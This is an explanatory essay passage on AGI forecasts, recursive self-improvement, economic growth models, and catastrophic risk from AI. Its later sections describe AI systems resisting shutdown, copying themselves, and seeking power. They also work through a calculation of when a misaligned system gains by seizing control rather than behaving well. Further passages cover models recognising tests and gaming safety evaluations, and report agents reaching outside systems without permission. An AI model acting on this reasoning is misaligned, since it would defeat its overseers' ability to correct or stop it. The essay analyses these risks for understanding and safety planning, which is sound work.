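A date for AGI can also refer to any of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish: capability, deployment and effect on society. Suppose that a computer scientist forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist forecasts "no large labour effect until 2045". They seem to contradict each other, but the following could happen:

- In 2030 a laboratory has a system that can do most desk work as well as people do. It is expensive to run, and few outsiders have access.
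- During the 2030s the system becomes cheaper. Firms first add it to existing jobs, and only later reorganise their work around it. In medicine and law, regulators and insurers take years to decide who is liable for its mistakes.
- By 2045 enough firms have reorganised for the change to show up in national employment figures.

In that case, both forecasts are correct. A delay of 15 years would be shorter than the one that followed the electrification of factories, but AI could spread even faster, which would make the economist wrong even if the computer scientist was right. Finding out whether the two disagree would require asking both about the same stage.

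Nearly all the forecasts above concern the first stage. AI Impacts asks about feasibility, and the AI Futures Project forecasts systems inside a company. Metaculus requires a public announcement, which could come well after the capability exists if a laboratory keeps its system secret. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, which belongs to the third stage.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still give very different dates. Experts also disagree about events that leave little room for interpretation. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

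Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that they will be enough with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Those who expect to need some new designs tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. A better definition of AGI would not settle this disagreement, but it would make it easier to tell who had been right.

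### How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, because no AGI forecast has come true in a way that everyone accepts. Some have clearly failed, including Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that experts' predictions looked no different from amateurs', or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Many forecasters predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

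The AI Impacts surveys do not fit that pattern well. The predicted date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the date itself moved earlier. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers resurveyed participants in the 2016 survey three years later, their combined date had moved back from 2062 to 2076.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance of their version of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, whose participants might be inclined to expect it early. These respondents gave the earliest 90% date of the four groups surveyed, but another group gave an earlier 10% date.

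The 10% date, 2022, has now passed, but that is little evidence of how good the forecast was. If HLMI had not arrived by then, a 10% forecast was quite reasonable. A 50% forecast for a single event is even harder to fault. The Brier score, the usual penalty for a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast therefore scores 0.25 either way. Judging forecasters requires many predictions with known outcomes.

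Narrower predictions about AI provide some evidence of how accurate forecasters are. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters predicted that it would solve 12.7% of the problems, and it solved 50.3%. In the 2022 tournament that also asked about extinction, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

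The respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey may have made a larger mistake in expecting AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. If OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is correct, they had the order wrong and their forecasts for mathematics were decades too late.

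Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tests with clear answers, such as mathematics, where developers can train a system on problems and check the results. The demanding definitions of AGI also cover robots, or every kind of desk work, where progress is harder to check and forecasters could still be too optimistic, so these errors don't justify moving every AGI date earlier.

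## What effects is AGI expected to have on research and the economy?

A date for AGI matters mainly because of what people expect to follow it. Some expect AI to speed up its own development until years of progress fit into months, and some expect the economy to grow faster than any country's ever has. Others think very little could change for a decade or more after AGI arrives. Much of this disagreement is about whether machines will do all of the work or only most of it.

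### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. His argument, with one step filled in, goes like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than any person.
2. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better one.
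3. The better machine could design one that is better still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quoted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good also said it was more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

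Generality matters here only because a machine that surpasses people at everything must also surpass them at designing machines. A system that excelled at AI research but was very bad at everything else would have the same effect. But an AGI that only matched a typical person at each task would be little use as an AI researcher, because a typical person can't do that job.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the steps. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 100 points better on some scale, the next improves on that by 50 points, the next by 25, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never reaches 200 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process holds up the rest.

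### When does the loop speed up?

The modern version of the argument turns this objection into a condition that researchers can try to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March 2025, claimed that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI did the research. A review by 22 researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies sets out the mathematics. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from a formula that economists use for innovation:

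dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

- A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work.
- λ is the benefit of having more researchers at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and slows if *r* is below 1.

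The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if the first took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* about 1.4 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months |
| *r* = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| *r* about 0.6 (λ = 0.62, β = 1.01) | 4.5 months | 5.9 months | 13 months | 51 months |

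The values in the top row are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate from them that progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about a year and a half.

The formula is not reliable for that long. If the doubling times in the top row keep shrinking, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that slow research. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* the same delays the tenfold mark to about two years.

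The important question is therefore whether *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. The estimates could also be biased in either direction. They come from years in which developers used ever more computing power, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. The number of researchers is also uncertain, because Ho and Whitfill had to estimate it by counting authors on published papers.

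### Obstacles to an explosion

AI research needs computing power to run experiments. Whether a shortage of computing power would hold back progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that if the elasticity between computing power and research labour is below 1, extra AI researchers cannot cause an explosion. Progress would explode only under conditions in which a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough. Their attempt to measure the elasticity was inconclusive. It depends partly on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models or small experiments remain informative.

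Another difficulty is that a large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the standard formula implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a given computer does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

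In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and each has its own *r*. He estimates *r* at 3.45 for capability, based on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and at 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49% of all his simulations, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are better evidence for his other conclusion, that efficiency is the thing to measure. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

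AI never does all of the research in this model, but an explosion can still occur if the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. An explosion may therefore neither require AGI nor produce it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and slowly elsewhere. It could also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones.

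### Has the loop started?

AI companies have published several figures about their own research:

- Anthropic says that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- It also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.
- Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, according to the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.
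- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The first two figures appear in Chan and colleagues' review and the others in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, but all of them come from companies that sell AI. Code is only part of research, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work AI had done. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but self-reports may still mislead. OpenAI's hundredfold increase started from very little. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February and about $600 in late August. The chart doesn't measure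 how much more researchers discover by using the agents.

Cunningham and colleagues try to use such figures to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if that gain is enough to double research effort in turn, which they estimate would require each point to increase effort by about 15%.

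The actual return seems lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic offered when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity then and multiplies it by four now, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

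However, the threshold is just as uncertain as the return. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. At ten times, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a return of 9% would be enough. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The return is probably also rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

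In a small METR study in 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that a software explosion would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. His forecast is about automation and doesn't imply acceleration, because progress in a fully automated laboratory would still slow down if *r* were below 1.

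Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, government planners should reconsider any scenario that puts AGI far in the future.

### Do new abilities appear without warning?

A few years ago, many researchers thought that larger models might gain important abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. When adding three-digit numbers, for example, models got almost every sum wrong until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

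Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. For example, a ten-digit answer might earn credit only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
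| 99% | 90% |

A model that gets steadily better at predicting each digit of an answer seems to learn arithmetic suddenly when only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the scores improved smoothly.

Researchers are good at predicting a model's average error on ordinary text. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley found that giving a small model extra training on a task can show whether larger models are about to master it. Their method worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power, which gives at most a year's warning at the rate developers have been increasing training computation. None of these methods would have predicted changes in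 technique, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

Gradual progress can have sudden effects. A bank that needs all ten digits of a number to be right can't use a system that gets only nine right. Similarly, an AI agent that gradually becomes more reliable at each step of a job may be useless to an employer one year and worth using the next.

### Why "most work" and "all work" differ

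Economists usually study automation by treating the economy as a collection of tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Their central assumption is that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs bricklayers.

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand. Output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task, the same average that gives most weight to an AI system's weakest ability. Suppose that people do one unit of every task, and machines then take over a share *a* of the tasks and do *m* units of each. People go on doing one unit of each remaining task. Output, which was 1, becomes

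Y = 1 / (*a*/*m* + 1 − *a*)

If machines take over 90% of tasks and do ten times as much of each, output rises to 1/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 5.3 times its original level. If they do a thousand times as much, it rises to only 9.9 times. It cannot reach 10 times, because people still do the remaining 10% of tasks at the old rate.

| Share of tasks automated | Limit on output if labour per remaining task stays the same | Limit if all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
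|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | none | none |

The limits in the last column are higher because the same number of workers is spread over fewer tasks. If machines take over 90% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 10%, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. The actual limits would probably lie between the two columns, since an accountant can't quickly become a nurse.

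Raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% increases the limit on output in the middle column tenfold, as much as going from 0% to 90%. "Most work" and "all work" are therefore very different targets. A system that did 60% of tasks could meet the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which covers "most economically valuable work", yet in the middle column it could multiply output by at most 2.5. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey target that covers every task, would remove the limit. Readers can infer little about growth from an AGI forecast unless it specifies which target it uses.

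Automated tasks also become cheap, so machines can do most of the tasks but only a small share of the work by value at the new prices. In the example where machines do a thousand times as much of 90% of the tasks, 99% of all spending goes on the 10% that people still do. Something like this happened to farming, which once employed most of the population and now makes up one or two per cent of output in many rich countries.

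All of this depends on the elasticity. If it were 1 or higher, there would be no limit even at 50%, because people would use more of whatever machines made cheap. Nobody knows what the elasticity would be in an economy transformed by AI. A task that looks like a bottleneck can also stop being one if people find a way around it, as they did when video calls replaced some business travel.

### From large gains to explosive growth

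In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined explosive growth as at least 30% a year, which doubles output in less than three years. Even a tenfold rise in output could fall short of that. Spread over thirty years, it would mean growth of about 8% a year, which is extremely fast for a rich country but well within what some poorer countries have achieved.

The usual argument for growth on that scale depends on machines that can do everything, including making more machines. In ordinary growth models, each extra machine adds less output than the last because the number of workers is limited. Machines that could replace workers would remove that limit. If an economy's machines could make a complete copy of themselves every two years, and their owners reinvested everything, output would grow by 41% a year. If machines also did the research, the copying time would fall and growth would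 speed up further.

Explosive growth in research output may not require full automation, according to work by Davidson, Houlden and two other economists that Chan and colleagues cite. The limits in the table rise with the share of tasks automated, so if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, no limit lasts long enough to matter. In the economists' model, this requires fast automation of both software and hardware research.

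Economic output can grow while wages fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate increasingly complex ones. In their model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can fall even before that if automation frees workers faster than investment creates equipment for them to use. The result depends on how many very complex tasks there are, which nobody has measured.

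Pascual Restrepo assumes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. The economy then automates every task that would hold up growth, though people may still do some of the others. Output eventually grows only as fast as computing power, which may or may not be explosive. Pay comes to depend on the computing power needed to do the same work. If a computer can do an hour of someone's job for $5, no employer has much reason to pay them more than that. Workers' share of national income approaches zero, but their wages do not necessarily fall to zero.

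### Small estimates and slow diffusion

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, reached a far smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied three estimates: the share of tasks AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those tasks for which employers would find it profitable to use AI within ten years (about 23%), and the average reduction in cost where it is used (about 14.4%). The product, 0.66%, is his upper estimate for the productivity gain over the whole decade.

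The method is reasonable for small changes, but its inputs describe the AI of around 2023. Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. AGI would change the inputs again, and if AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the formula would give 25%. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a forecast for a decade without AGI, not evidence about what AGI would do. People who predict explosive growth could accept that forecast.

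Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of AI capability would bring sudden economic change. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test, an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. In their view, a company could build an AGI by almost any definition without immediately changing the economy, because firms would still have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, as they did with electricity. They expect this to take decades.

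Their argument relies on people and institutions setting the pace of adoption. A sufficiently general system might partly avoid this limit. Manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to make good use of electric motors, but a system that could join a company as a remote employee, read its emails and learn from colleagues would fit into the existing organisation. New firms could also organise around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Liability, licensing and the need for real-world testing would remain serious obstacles in medicine or construction, but less so in software.

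The data so far mostly fit the slow view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average. If productivity here means output per worker, that implies about 0.6% fewer jobs. These changes are modest, but the expected three-year productivity gain is twice what Acemoglu estimated for a decade. Output figures also leave out part of the benefit, because people value chatbots at considerably more than they pay for them.

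Physical and political limits could slow things further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI companies have adopted the technology much faster, as OpenAI's spending on coding agents shows. An AI laboratory is probably the easiest place to automate, since the work is digital, success is often measurable and the staff understand the tools. AI research could therefore become much faster while most firms still report no effect. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy for a while, but firms would be adopting systems that improved much faster than electric motors did.

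## Does extreme risk from AI depend on AGI?

If AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to notice and correct mistakes. But people feared losing control of machines long before the term AGI existed, and one early version of that fear included machines that could do only a single job.

### From Turing to Bostrom

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected them to take control eventually, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing's machines are both general and superhuman, but he did not explain why they would use their superiority to take control.

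Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), thought that people could lose control of machines no more intelligent than themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that IBM's checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer no longer knew what tactics it would use. If a machine also acts faster than people can follow, it may finish the job before they understand what it is doing, so an off switch is little help.

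Speed is dangerous when the machine has the wrong purpose. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs automatically for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. In another, a government trains a machine on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Both machines are narrow, and the second could kill millions of people.

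At the first annual AGI conference, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because they help it play good chess, and would need no malice or fear of death. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condensed the point about self-protection to the claim that you should try to stay on if "being turned off means that you play no chess".

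He also doubted that simple prohibitions would work. In his conference talk, which Self-Aware Systems published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a system that feels nauseous whenever it considers changing its own code. The system could treat the nausea as a problem to solve and build a second program to do the modified computations.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a reply by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, objects that on Omohundro's reasoning people should already be afraid of simple chess algorithms. Real chess programs don't justify that fear, because a program like Deep Blue compares sequences of moves on a board and doesn't consider whether it will be switched off. But Omohundro's robot has to know that it is a machine, that people can turn it off and that more computers would improve its play. It has a narrow goal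 but broad knowledge, so his argument doesn't apply to narrow AI in the usual sense, even though his example is chess.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed these ideas into two theses, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought to a much wider audience. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

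### The loss-of-control argument

Put together, these ideas give an argument with four premises.

1. Someone builds a system that is competent in most of the areas through which people gain and keep power, such as software, business, science, persuasion and strategy.
2. The system pursues goals that differ from people's own.
3. Power is a means to most goals, so the system has a reason to seek it.
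4. People fail to correct or stop the system.

If all four are true, people lose control of the system, perhaps permanently. The premises require different things of a machine.

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Wide competence | Generality, but not superhuman level |
| 2. Different goals | Only autonomy, in the sense that the system pursues goals without step-by-step instructions |
| 3. Power as a means | Autonomy, and enough knowledge of the world to see what power is good for |
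| 4. Failure of correction | Superhuman ability in at least one relevant respect, such as speed, unless people are careless |

The first premise comes closest to AGI, but the two are not the same. A system that cannot draw or keep a beat would fail some definitions of AGI but could still run a company or a cyberattack, and could hire people for whatever it cannot do. A machine that only answered questions would count as an AGI under some definitions, but the argument would not apply to it, because it need not have aims of its own.

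The orthogonality thesis gives the second premise limited support. Bostrom claims only that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that developers are likely to produce them. The likelihood depends on how developers train their systems. Wiener's examples suggest that people often state their purposes badly. But today's models learn from human writing and human feedback, which probably makes complete indifference to human concerns less likely than in a machine built from scratch. Smaller differences between their goals and people's are still possible, and a small difference can matter a great deal in a powerful system.

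The third premise has exceptions, and Bostrom himself describes several. An agent may give up some of its present goals so that others will trust it. It may not find extra resources worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to use them, or if rivals of similar strength already hold them. But he argues that modest goals don't guarantee modest behaviour. A machine that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for could go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking its count, as long as it loses nothing by doing so.

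A simple calculation shows how much the premise depends on the machine's situation. Suppose that a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it cooperates with people. If it seizes control, its chance rises to 99%, but if it tries and fails, people shut it down and its chance is zero. Trying to seize control is the better choice only if the attempt is more than about 91% likely to succeed (0.90/0.99). If people oppose the goal and cooperation offers only a 20% chance, an attempt makes sense when it is just over 20% likely to succeed. Power-seeking therefore becomes more attractive as the system gets stronger or as its goals conflict more with what people will allow. A weak system with unwelcome goals would do best to behave well for the time being, which is why Bostrom warns against treating cooperation as proof of safety.

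How bad the outcome is depends on the fourth premise. A fast and skilful program could escape control for a few hours and damage a hospital's network without being an AGI. To keep control of the world against the combined efforts of governments, companies and other AI systems, a program would need a very large advantage. A single AGI with the abilities of a median person would not have one, though millions of copies working together might. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion matters to the argument because it could create such an advantage before people had time to react.

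Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even an AGI that shares its users' goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase this risk. Gubrud gave a similar warning in 1997 about armies that never refuse an order. How far alignment conflicts with preventing misuse depends on whose goals the AGI follows. One that follows its developer's intentions could refuse to help a terrorist, but it would not protect anyone from the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment need not increase misuse in principle, and they put much of their hope in good governance.

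### Google DeepMind's safety plan

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to avoid "severe harm", meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. For most risks, they would release a technology gradually and fix problems as they appear, but they think severe harm requires precautions in advance, even though there is little evidence at that stage. They cite as a precedent the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to show by calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

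They plan for "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level in Morris and colleagues' grid. But they use this level only for illustration, because different abilities make different harms possible and no single level marks the point where the risks begin. They sort the risks into four areas:

- misuse, when a user deliberately has the system cause harm, for example by helping to attack a power station
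- misalignment, when the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend, such as giving a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong
- mistakes, when the system causes harm without knowing it, for instance by overloading a power line that it didn't know needed maintenance
- structural risks, which arise from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together, with no single one at fault

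Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) apply to AI in general, not just to AGI. Their plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and they think structural risks need new norms and institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

To prevent misuse, developers would test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting it from theft. A team would then test the safeguards by attacking them, with extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

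Misalignment is harder to test for, because a person may be unable to judge the work of a more capable system. One proposal is to have two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers while a human judges the exchange. As a second line of defence, the company would treat the model like an employee it does not trust, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. This defence does not depend on the model having the right goals. The training addresses the second of the four premises, and the monitoring addresses the fourth.

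The idea of AGI therefore sets the scope of the plan, under which researchers prepare for systems that people cannot easily supervise and leave superintelligence for later. The idea doesn't determine when the company should act, which for misuse depends on tests of particular abilities.

The plan also assumes that gradual growth in computing power and research effort will not produce large jumps in ability. Shah and colleagues allow that progress could still be very fast in calendar time. Testing a model every few months could then miss a great deal, and it would make more sense to test after each fixed increase in computing power and research effort. If abilities do jump, a model could acquire a dangerous ability that nobody had prepared for.

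### Testing for dangerous abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to manage extreme risks from AI without deciding what counts as AGI. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities contributed to the paper. It defines extreme risks as those of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. It proposes testing every leading model for whether it could cause such harm and whether it would tend to.

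For the first question they listed nine abilities:

- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- political strategy
- acquiring or building weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing AI
- awareness of its own situation, including whether it is being tested
- copying itself and paying for its own computers

To answer the second question, testers would look for signs that a model resists being shut down, seeks power or pursues goals that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user controlled it or that its own goals were bad.

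Early tests were fairly modest. Before GPT-4's release, an outside group called ARC Evals tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word.

Shevlane and colleagues also explained how tests could fail. Models may have abilities that nobody has yet found a way to bring out. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that it did much better when it wrote out its reasoning. Developers could train a model to pass a safety test without making it safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. A model could also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

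Developers made the approach company policy within about a year. By May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of a hazardous ability that require stronger safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

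A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working programs to exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI first used a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it worked out how an HTML file opened in a well-protected browser could take over the computer. It also combined several flaws in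 an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and at first limited its advanced security features to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In 2026, AI agents in tests had reached external computer systems without permission, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites one such incident as a further reason for stronger safeguards.

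OpenAI did all this without deciding whether Astra was an AGI. Its announcement of the Critical rating never mentions the term, and Brockman left the question open at the model's launch two days later. Critics could therefore deny that Astra was an AGI and still accept that it needed special precautions. If the company had promised safeguards only for an AGI, it would have had to decide whether Astra was one before applying them.

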